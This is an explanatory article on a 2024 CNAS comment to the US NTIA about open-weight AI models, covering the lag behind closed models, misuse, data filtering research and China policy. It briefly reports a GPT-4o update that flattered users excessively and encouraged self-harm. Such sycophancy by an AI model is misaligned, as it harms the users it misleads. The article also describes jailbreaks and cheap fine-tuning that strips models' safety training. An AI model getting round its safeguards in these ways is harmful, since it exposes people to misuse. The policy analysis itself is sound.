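# The Center for a New American Security's 2024 comment on open-weight AI models

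## The 2024 consultation and who wrote the filing

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public what, if anything, the government should do about the most capable such models. It received 332 replies, including Caleb Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published in part on its website. In the filing, Withers expected open models to have growing trouble keeping up with the best closed ones. He also argued that public weights make misuse harder to prevent, and that China stood to gain from American releases.

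### What changes when the weights are public

A language model turns an input into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the model weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, the developer's software runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights towards values that give better outputs. The result is mostly a large file of numbers. A model is more than its weights, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report published that July after the consultation. Performance also depends on the architecture (how the calculations fit together), the training procedure and the data, which for a large language model can run to trillions of word fragments. But anyone who has the weights has the result of all that work, even if the developer never explains how it was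 done.

Users of an open-weight model have the model file themselves. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API) and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore screen requests, refuse some of them and cut off users who misbehave.

That user can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on a smaller set of data. This can teach it a language or a specialism, or alter how it responds. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. OpenAI spent around $100 million training GPT-4. In a 2023 paper that NTIA cites, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its performance. These are different models, so the two figures don't give a true ratio, but the gap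 is huge. A user can also change a model without new data, by storing the weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine, or by merging several models into one.

The user can also run the model on a private machine or on one rented from a cloud company. A hospital or a bank can then use it without sending records to the developer, but the developer can no longer see what anyone does with the model. For example, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to catch and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI told NTIA that this would have been impossible had the weights been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

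Users can keep an open-weight model they have downloaded, whatever the developer later decides. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, can take a file down, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users send pieces of a file to one another, so no single party controls distribution.

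Safeguards on closed models can still fail. People find prompts that bypass a model's refusals ("jailbreaks"), and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which researchers have used to remove GPT-4's protections. Even so, NTIA found significantly fewer safeguards on open-weight models overall. Developers also have options between open and closed release. They can give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce.

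### The executive order and the request for comment

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 covered models whose weights are widely available. It required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to gather views from companies, academics and civil society, and then send the president a report with policy recommendations. NTIA mainly handles broadband and the radio spectrum, but it is also by law the president's principal adviser on information policy.

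The order confined the exercise to what it called dual-use foundation models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it had to satisfy several conditions together:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
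- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes means weights;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to perform at a high level, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such risks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of targets. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation, a danger NTIA still called "as-yet speculative" in July 2024.

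The clause about easy modification matters a good deal for open weights because fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards. Under the order, a model met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards to keep users from the dangerous capability. The size condition works less well. Evo, a model of DNA sequences with about 7 billion parameters, is too small to meet it, yet the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that within a month of Evo's release someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. NTIA seems to have recognized this problem, since it also invited comment on models outside the definition.

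NTIA (2024) launched its request for comment on 21 February. The official text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. The request did not presuppose that restrictions were coming. The agency listed benefits first: cheaper access for small businesses and universities, more competition, closer outside scrutiny of the models, and help for people resisting authoritarian governments. It then listed harms, including sexual images made without consent and mass disinformation. The agency also acknowledged that "widely available" had no agreed meaning and asked whether to define it by the number of recipients, suggesting 10,000 or a million as possible thresholds.

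NTIA considered national security from the start. In a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, it asked its audience how foreign adversaries might use open-weight models and how the same models could serve American security. Withers had the most to contribute on questions close to these.

NTIA (2024) reported receiving 332 written comments by 5 April. Commenters included developers on both sides of the question, such as Meta, OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face, as well as RAND, the American Civil Liberties Union, the US Chamber of Commerce and individuals. NTIA based its July report largely on these comments and two public events. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently.

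### The questions the filing answered

The Federal Register text contains nine numbered questions, most with lettered parts. Commenters could answer as many or as few as they liked. The answers that CNAS published address these:

| Question | What NTIA asked |
|---|---|
| 1.b | How long does it take for an open model to match a closed one after the closed one's release? How will that interval change, and what drives it? |
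| 2 | How do the risks of widely available weights compare with the risks of weights that stay private? |
| 3 | What benefits do models with widely available weights have over fully closed models? |
| 3.d | How can the spread of open models support US national security, and how might it hinder or further human rights? |
| 6.a | In which ways is open-source software policy a guide to policy on model weights, and in which ways is it not? |
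| 7.b | How might widely available weights help or frustrate government regulation of AI? |

Withers's answer to question 2 combines 7.b with several of question 2's own parts: whether states or other actors could use open weights to create new security threats, how those threats compare with those from closed models and ordinary software, and which risks are the most severe or the most likely. The published answer to 3.d covers national security but not human rights.

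CNAS published no answer to some of NTIA's most practical questions. NTIA asked which evaluations could show whether a release is safe (5.a), what role the government should take in supporting or restricting the availability of weights (7.d), and whether the amount of computation used in training is a sensible threshold for regulation (8.b). Withers may have had views on these questions, since CNAS posted only "selected excerpts" of the response. CNAS's summary of the whole response includes a part on how policies for model weights fit with policies across the rest of an AI system's life, which the excerpts cover only briefly.

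Two other signs suggest that CNAS left a fair amount out of the excerpts. A stray note number, 58, remains near the end, so the complete version has at least that many notes, and the web version prints none of them. NTIA also quotes two sentences from the filing and places both on page 9, but only about a thousand words come before the first of them in the excerpts. That would not normally fill eight pages, although long notes and reprinted questions could account for some of the difference.

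### Withers, CNAS and the authorship

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007 to research national security and defence. Its Technology and National Security program works on artificial intelligence and the hardware behind it. In April 2024 CNAS introduced Withers as a "CNAS expert", with no job title. His later papers listed under the program, all co-authored, concern federal priorities for AI research, semiconductor imports, and AI infrastructure on Department of Energy land.

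CNAS's announcement names only Withers as the person who submitted the response. NTIA's report cites the same text under two names, as a "Center for a New American Security Comment" in an endnote on Chinese AI labs and as a "Caleb Withers Comment" in another on coding models, so a reader could easily mistake it for two submissions. Both quoted sentences appear a few paragraphs apart in the excerpts that CNAS published under Withers's name, which also fits the single page number in the endnotes. NTIA's staff probably just labelled one document in two ways.

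The same endnotes cite another CNAS publication that is easy to confuse with the filing, Paul Scharre's report *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*. CNAS released it on 13 March 2024, two weeks before the comment deadline. NTIA took from it Scharre's projection that training the most advanced models could need 1,000 times more computing power than GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

It is harder to settle whether Withers was speaking for CNAS or for himself. Other think tanks made this explicit. For example, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, written for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technology, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) state on the opening page that the views are their own. CNAS's announcement does not specify whether the views are Withers's or the institution's. NTIA's labels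 do not help, because the agency cites Chilson and Whitehair as "The Abundance Institute Comment" despite their disclaimer. The arguments are therefore best credited to Withers, with CNAS as the publisher, and not treated as an official CNAS position.

The date of submission is also uncertain. CNAS posted the excerpts on 4 April 2024, eight days after the deadline. Withers mentions Claude 3, which Anthropic released on 4 March, so he finished writing after that, presumably by the 27 March deadline. The entry in docket NTIA-2023-0009 on Regulations.gov would give the exact day, and the full PDF might say whose views these are. Neither was consulted here, so the account below relies on the published excerpts and NTIA's two quotations.

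## What the filing said about the lag, misuse and benefits of open models

NTIA asked in question 1.b how long open models take to match closed ones, and how this lag would change. The lag matters for policy because if a closed model can do something dangerous, the government has until an open model catches up to work out a response. Withers thought the lag might grow.

### Four reasons for a longer lag

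Withers acknowledged that well-funded companies, especially Meta, had shown a strong commitment to releasing increasingly powerful models. But he expected four pressures to make it harder for open developers to keep up.

The first was cost. Withers thought higher spending on training was the largest driver of progress in the best models, and he expected training costs to pass $1 billion within a few years if current trends continued. Several developers might then be unable to afford training near the frontier. Releasing a model's weights makes training even harder to afford if it reduces what the developer can earn from that model, since that income has to pay for the next one.

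Withers gave the example of Mistral, which had published the weights of its earlier flagship models. In early 2024 it made its new one, Mistral Large, available only through online interfaces and APIs, including through a partnership with Microsoft. Withers judged that Mistral Large would otherwise have been among the most powerful models anyone could download. Mistral's chief executive asked on X for "a little patience", saying that 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips "only got us that far". This is good evidence that cost pressures can lead a developer to keep a model closed, but weaker evidence that open developers were losing the ability to build strong models, because Mistral had trained one and then chose not to release its weights. Such choices can widen the lag even if nobody's skills decline, and the lag can shrink again when a developer changes its mind.

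The second pressure was developers' growing secrecy about their methods. They had published most of the ideas behind GPT-3 and its successors. In 2017, Google described the transformer, the architecture that all the most powerful language models use. OpenAI later published its method of training models to follow instructions with human feedback, and Google published its "Chinchilla" results on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 without detailed accounts of how they work. Competitors then have to rediscover the methods, which takes time and failed experiments. Withers mentioned credible leaks about GPT-4, but he expected catching up to become harder if the leading labs also tightened their security.

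Third, good training data was running short. Until at least 2022, there was enough high-quality public text, and computing power was the bottleneck. Rivals could approximate GPT-3's training data because OpenAI had described the mix and most of it was public. Larger training runs need more good text. Withers expected the strongest future models to use data more efficiently, or to learn from private data or from synthetic data, which developers generate for training. Buying or generating data is expensive, and the leading labs had stopped disclosing what they used.

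The last pressure was price competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun selling cheaper and faster versions of their best models, and Withers thought these were generally the best available across a wide range of prices and speeds. Open models had traditionally been strong on price and speed. In the published excerpts, Withers doesn't explain how this competition would lengthen the lag. Presumably, if customers can buy a good, cheap closed model, fewer will use open ones, and developers will have less reason to fund the next open release.

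The forecast depends mostly on funding. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, similarly told NTIA that funding was the main obstacle for open models and could disappear at the whim of a few wealthy backers. This dependence also makes the forecast fragile, because one rich company or government willing to give its models away could offset much of the financial pressure. The excerpts do not address how long Meta or anyone else might do so.

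### Estimates from other filers

The excerpts give no lag in months, although NTIA had asked for an estimate. The full filing may contain one. An NTIA endnote collects other commenters' answers. Three commenters gave figures: the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group; Unlearn.AI, which applies AI to clinical trials; and Stability AI, which releases open models. Databricks and Meta, which also have a stake in open models, answered without giving a figure.

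| Filer | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years | Benchmark scores of the leading open and closed models |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 to 12 months | Human ratings of open models against OpenAI's closed ones |
| Stability AI | 8 to 10 months, down from about 28 | Time that open models took to rival or pass particular OpenAI models |
| Databricks | No figure; "not far behind" and perhaps closing | Development cycles of open and closed models |
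| Meta | No general estimate possible | Too many variables, including developers' business models |

CAIP and Stability AI, whose estimates were furthest apart, measured different things. CAIP compared the best open models with the best closed ones. Stability AI counted the months until open models rivalled GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had by then surpassed with GPT-4, released in March 2023. Both estimates could therefore be right. Stability AI's claim that the gap was closing is weaker. Its starting figure of 28 months is the time an open model took to approach GPT-2, but OpenAI itself published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, about nine months after announcing it.

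The filers also disagreed about policy. CAIP's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, while Databricks wanted open weights allowed even for frontier models. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested asking the developers but acknowledged that they might not answer. NTIA wrote only that open models would probably match closed ones "within months or years".

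Withers's forecast contradicted the view of Databricks and Stability AI that the gap was closing. The excerpts give no starting figure, so later measurements can test only the direction of his forecast.

### Why misuse is harder to prevent

Withers started from the controls a closed provider has, such as filtering requests and cutting off users. These controls run on the provider's systems, so someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

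Most developers fine-tune their models to refuse harmful instructions, so the released weights include some protection. But Withers pointed out that this training had largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities. Safeguards on open models were therefore cheap to remove, as NTIA also found.

Finally, the developer cannot recall the weights if someone later discovers a dangerous capability or a new technique that unlocks one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to illustrate this. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

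Withers conceded that a particular release matters less once more capable open models appear. Developers can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* how the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave wider access, and it published the weights last.

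The weakest part of Withers's argument is probably the claim about underlying capabilities. If a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, removing the model's safeguards would expose much less, and the developer's inability to recall it would also matter less.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Withers was writing about fine-tuning, but researchers have since had more success with filtering, or removing text on dangerous subjects before the main training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without text related to biological threats. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after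 the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool could provide part of what they lacked.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, improved on this by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though all these models are tiny by current standards.

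In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to predict some of that text badly. At about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone, but this was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data.

Undoing data filtering can cost very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but about $80 of computing time restored the largest model's lost performance. The researchers estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures assume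 that the attacker already has suitable data.

Results also depend on what developers filter and how thoroughly. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found no clear effect on the model's biology skills. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that filtering was also a weak safeguard for Evo 2, a biology model, although its relevant abilities remained modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and warns of high costs and filtering errors.

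So Withers was right about fine-tuning, but developers now have a better option than he described. Filtering mainly protects against people who don't have the removed data. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may become attackers' main bottleneck, more than computing power, and they note that the research datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to produce. A government may already have such data, a possibility central to Withers's argument about cyberattacks.

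### Private data and cyberattacks

Fine-tuning can add skills as well as remove safeguards. Withers gave the example of programming, where the best models were either the most capable general models or derived from them, and had usually been trained on curated collections of code. He thought hacking might work the same way. He believed AI models still lacked sophisticated offensive cyber skills partly because little of the most relevant training data was public. That data includes exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a software flaw) and records of how people developed them.

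Intelligence agencies and military hacking units produce this kind of material. If an open model came close to being useful for serious cyber operations, a state could fine-tune it on its own files and get a much more dangerous system. Testing the model at release would miss this because the testers wouldn't have those files. Withers therefore wanted the US government to assess regularly whether adversaries hold non-public datasets that they could use to adapt leading models to threaten American security. The excerpts don't say which agency should do this or how it would learn about another state's secret data. NTIA's report similarly noted that fine-tuning might help most where attackers operate often enough to have rich training data.

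There is little direct evidence either way. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training on puzzles from hacking competitions, and it still performed below OpenAI's closed model o3. But such puzzles are a poor substitute for a state's operational records.

Withers's premise that sophisticated cyber skills had not yet appeared is now out of date. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scored 32% on a test of developing exploits for recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model was still well behind the best closed models. This result from a commercial developer suggests that scarce data was less of a barrier than Withers thought, but a state with private data might still improve such a model further.

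Filtering may help less here than in biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model that knows nothing about exploits would be bad at finding and fixing software flaws.

### The benefits, and their limits

Withers listed three benefits of open weights. Researchers can examine how a model's inner workings affect what it does. Developers can customize a model, for example by fine-tuning it on data from their field or making it run more efficiently. Customers can host a model themselves, which may reduce the risk of outsiders seeing their data or of losing access because a provider has an outage or retires the model.

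Withers added two qualifications. The first was that without documentation of the training data and process, outside users still know less about the model than its developer does. This mostly limits research, and to some extent customization. Tse and colleagues agree that weights alone do not let anyone fully reproduce the training, but they point out that some research on a model's internal workings is impossible without them. Withers's second qualification was that running or fine-tuning the largest models is not feasible on consumer hardware. For those models, self-hosting and customization benefit organisations that can buy or rent substantial computing power.

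The hardware limit also affects misuse. Tse and colleagues expect the added risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because others can't easily run or modify them. This fits Withers's focus on states. But the hardware limit offers only limited protection, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version on to people who couldn't have done so themselves.

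His list is also fairly short. Tse and colleagues add more competition between AI companies, better support for languages that commercial developers neglect, and help for cyber defenders, who can run and adapt a model on their own systems. The benefit to defenders counts directly against the cyber argument. The published excerpts don't discuss it, though the full filing might.

### Is open-source software a good comparison?

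Withers accepted that open weights bring some of the same benefits as open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. But he thought the comparison, which supporters of open weights often make, did not hold for security.

He argued that the main worry with ordinary software is a flaw that lets someone attack the user, and publishing the code lets more people find and fix the flaw. With a powerful AI model, the user may be the attacker, and publishing the weights makes the safeguards easier to remove. He also objected that people write and can read source code, but model weights are numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Outsiders therefore struggle to isolate a bug or a hidden backdoor, and even a well-understood weakness may be hard to fix.

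The Open Source Initiative (2024), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, told NTIA that the comparison was "highly relevant". Its best evidence was research that valued open-source software at $8.8 trillion and estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. It also argued that the freedom to use software for any purpose had been essential to open-source software's success, and that open AI systems improve safety by letting independent researchers study their risks.

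These figures do little to weaken Withers's objection, which was about security, and he had already accepted several of the benefits. The Open Source Initiative also acknowledged that its software definition does not fully cover AI, that it is unclear what counts as a model's "source code", and that there is an "ongoing tension" between openness and safety. Its draft definition of open-source AI required access to the preferred form for making modifications, and weights released without the training data or code might not meet that standard. The record of open-source software is therefore weaker evidence for open weights than for fully open AI systems.

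But Withers drew the contrast too sharply, because some ordinary software is also dangerous when misused. NTIA mentions Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into computer systems, which defenders use to imitate attackers. Governments have mostly tolerated such tools, so software policy offers a precedent for technology that helps both attackers and defenders. How far that precedent applies to a given model depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

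Withers recommended testing claims about openness empirically where possible. As an example, he said that access to a model's weights seems to help people discover particularly strong attacks on it. Defenders can use these discoveries to improve their models, but attackers can also use them, sometimes against other systems. NTIA cites a jailbreak that researchers found on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic could update the models on their own servers in response, but Meta could not update the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

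## The filing's case on China and how NTIA answered in July 2024

On national security, Withers answered that the spread of open-weight models gives the United States no special advantage, because people abroad can run, test and build on the same files as Americans. He added that US adversaries would probably gain more in some ways.

### Why adversaries might gain more

This is partly because developers lose control of a model once it is downloaded. Many users have legitimate reasons to want that, but it is particularly useful to bad actors. The rest of the argument is that the United States led its adversaries in AI in 2024, and a country with weaker models gains more from a foreign release than one that already has better models. The weaker country's labs can use the released model as it is, build on it or imitate it.

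Withers also argued that open weights "effectively circumvent" US chip export controls. The controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and so limit Chinese labs' ability to train models that need a lot of computing power. But by downloading finished weights, Chinese labs could obtain models that they could not train themselves, or could not afford to. He noted that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had named dual-use foundation models among the systems that motivated its 2023 update. The department was therefore restricting chips partly to slow China's development of models that an American company could legally post online.

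"Circumvent" is a little strong, though, because someone who downloads a model doesn't need the chips to train it but still needs chips to run it. NTIA similarly noted in an endnote that how much computing power someone saves depends on how much they then use the model. Open weights probably weaken the controls most for an intelligence agency that wants a few copies of a capable model, and least for a company that wants to serve millions of customers or train a better one.

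### The suggested release strategy

Withers also said releases might help the United States, because adversaries with free access to good American models may rely on them and neglect their own research. He compared this to the choice policymakers face over chip exports. Selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers, while cutting it off may push it to develop replacements faster.

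Weights give the United States less leverage than chips do. A government can stop chip shipments, and a buyer who wants to expand needs more chips. Released weights can be copied without limit, so the United States can withhold only the next model. That threat works only while American developers build better models than Chinese labs. Free models might still slow Chinese research if labs settle for adapting them, but the published excerpts don't show how often this happens.

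Withers called his proposal "a potentially attractive strategy", which is weaker than a recommendation. While the US lead lasted, policy would encourage the spread of models and architectures "near or slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" and discourage the spread of the most advanced US capabilities. Presumably a Chinese lab would gain little from a model only slightly better than its own, but would still have a reason to use it.

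He gave no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that China's best model performs as well as the best US model did 12 months ago, and that every US model is ranked by how many months it is behind the US frontier. Here, "slightly ahead" means up to 3 months ahead of China's best model, and "most advanced" means within 3 months of the US frontier.

| China's gap | US models to encourage | US models to discourage | What follows |
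|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 to 12 months behind the frontier | 0 to 3 months behind | No advice on models 3 to 9 months behind |
| 6 months | 3 to 6 months behind | 0 to 3 months behind | The two ranges meet |
| 3 months | 0 to 3 months behind | 0 to 3 months behind | The two ranges are identical |

With a 12-month gap, the rule clearly favours releasing a model that is 10 months behind the frontier and holding back the newest one, but it leaves a wide middle range undecided. With a 3-month gap, it contradicts itself, because the only models slightly ahead of China's are also the most advanced. The two instructions conflict whenever the gap is smaller than the sum of the two margins, here 6 months. Smaller margins would delay the conflict, but officials would then have to measure the gap very precisely. Commenters' estimates of a similar gap, the lag between open and closed models,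 ranged from 6 to 18 months. If the US lead disappears, Withers's condition fails and the strategy no longer applies.

Following the rule could also shrink the gap. Suppose, pessimistically, that Chinese labs can match each US release within a month, and that American developers then release a model 3 months more advanced than the last. Each month, the Chinese labs would make 3 months of progress while the US frontier advanced by one. After three rounds, the gap would have fallen from 12 months to 6.

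### Designs can outlast weights

How quickly Chinese labs could catch up this way depends on what they learn from a release. Withers thought insights into architecture and training could matter for longer than the weights. Publishing weights necessarily reveals the architecture and lets others experiment with ways to improve the model after its main training. For example, he said leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well.

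This is a problem for his strategy. If the United States encourages the spread of architectures, it gives away what he considered more durable. A lab that can train its own equivalent of Llama also depends less on Meta than one that only downloads Llama. And withholding the weights of the best models achieves less if their developers publish the methods.

The strategy can at least partly survive this objection. The designs behind older models are often already public, so releasing another one may reveal little. Labs that keep copying American designs may also still be neglecting their own. The developers of the best models had already become more secretive about their methods. But in that case much of the protection comes from secrecy, and the excerpts contain no advice on what developers should keep secret.

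In the excerpts, Withers discusses cyber operations by states and the chip controls, but not battlefield use. He proposes neither a ban on releasing weights nor a licence requirement. He also does not specify what "discouraging" a release would involve, which could range from a private request to a company to an export rule. He may address these points elsewhere in the full response.

### The case against restrictions

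Castro (2024) drew nearly the opposite conclusion about China in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, a comment written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. He expected open models to exist whatever the United States did, so the important question was who would make them. He argued that if the US government restricted American developers, China and other countries would supply them instead, and some American firms would consider moving abroad. The government would then have less influence over the best open models and less oversight of their risks.

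Castro relied partly on the history of encryption. In the early 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann created PGP, a free program that encrypted messages much more strongly than the export rules allowed. The government investigated him but eventually dropped the case. Castro concluded that such restrictions had failed to keep encryption from bad actors and had hurt American users and businesses.

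The comparison is weaker for frontier models. One programmer could write PGP, but training a frontier model takes far more money and hardware than one person has. In 2024, a few American companies could keep their best models out of most people's reach for a while by not releasing the weights. This works less well as more countries learn to train good models, so Castro's argument depends on foreign labs being able and willing to publish competitive ones, as Chinese labs later did. Castro's argument is also stronger against a general restriction than against Withers's strategy. Withers wanted American models at about China's level to spread, which would help fill the void that worried Castro, so the two disagree mainly about the most advanced models.

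Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI hosts a response that 21 people signed in a personal capacity (Stanford HAI, 2024). They wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as search engines. To assess this risk, the assessor identifies the threat and the existing attacks and defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how well society could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

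The signatories had applied this framework to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. AI-generated sexual abuse images of children were the only kind for which they found a complete analysis showing a marginal risk that existing measures did not adequately address. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk considerable for nonconsensual sexual images and low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because AI also helps defenders. The low rating is a reason to be less alarmed about the cyber risks of the models available in early 2024, but Withers was worried about later models that states could fine-tune on secret data.

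Stanford HAI's signatories concluded that NTIA had too little evidence to make a decisive recommendation. They also warned against rules that would burden open developers more than closed ones, such as liability for harms that the original developer cannot easily control. They did not discuss China. Their framework works better for particular kinds of misuse than for Withers's broader concern, because it is hard to identify the "attack" when a release helps a rival country's whole AI industry.

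### NTIA's marginal-risk test

NTIA was already thinking in these terms. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment deadline, its head, Alan Davidson, said that NTIA had learned the importance of focusing on marginal risks and benefits. In its July report, NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It differs in size between dual-use foundation models with open weights and those without.
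2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

The purpose was to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA added that releasing an unsafe system would not be wise just because equally unsafe ones already existed.

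Withers's argument about chips holds up fairly well under this test. It satisfies the first condition because Chinese labs can download an open model but not a closed one. It helps with the second because those labs can train small models with the chips they have, so the controls matter most for large ones. The third is harder to meet, because a new release adds little if an equally good model is already public. The resulting rule is close to Withers's own, except that he compared a US model with the best Chinese one, while NTIA compared future releases with the weights that anyone had already published.

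The third condition also creates a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already released, and their findings may not apply well to future ones. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models.

### Geopolitical risks and benefits

NTIA accepted much of Withers's case. It wrote that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including "countries of concern", its term for rival states. By using the US models, developers there could avoid the cost of training and spend the money on better products, marketing or talent. Open weights could also undercut the purpose of the chip controls.

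NTIA also discussed military use, which the published excerpts do not. Open models are fairly cheap and can run where network connections are poor, so a military can integrate them into its systems more easily. The agency listed possible uses such as target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. American developers would not know if a military used their models in these ways. NTIA said some foreign actors were already experimenting with such uses, but described the marginal risk to military research as unknown.

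NTIA was also unsure whether reliance on US models would slow rivals' own research, and wrote that the trade-off depended on the country. It pointed out that the state-backed hackers OpenAI had caught were using closed models, so adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available.

The agency saw larger benefits than Withers did. If American models are free, other countries may build their AI industries around them, and the United States may find it easier to shape international norms. Open models could also strengthen ties with partners that support them, such as South Korea, Taiwan and France, and lead developing countries to use fewer models from countries of concern.

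Withers emphasised that everyone can use an American open model. The United States may still gain if everyone chooses American models over a rival's, but the published excerpts do not address this possibility. NTIA did not estimate this benefit, and it conceded that applications built on US weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a web version of the report's chapter on policy options, compares three approaches: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions could include bans, export controls on weights, licences, or a requirement to widen access in stages. They might stop countries of concern from building on particular advanced models, but they might also drive talent and investment abroad. The risks would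 persist if other capable countries kept publishing weights, much as Castro had argued. Some commenters believed that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

NTIA recommended a three-step monitoring plan because the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time or ruling out future restrictions. A ban would also have prevented some of the research needed to learn more.

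To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits of foundation models and require them where it had the authority. The audits would cover closed models too, because their abilities are a good guide to what open models will do later. Agencies would also maintain a list of specific risks, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would measure the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway." Withers expected this lag to grow. NTIA also wanted better definitions than a simple parameter count. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had beaten its Llama 2 model with 70 billion on several tests, although only the Llama 2 model met the executive order's size condition.

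If a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to models. It could also take measures that don't target models, such as controlling dangerous materials.

An appendix illustrates the process with a model that helps someone in the United States make a weapon. In this example, if a person with a specialised master's degree could do this with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the task required a doctorate and the supplier was heavily regulated, the government would not need to act.

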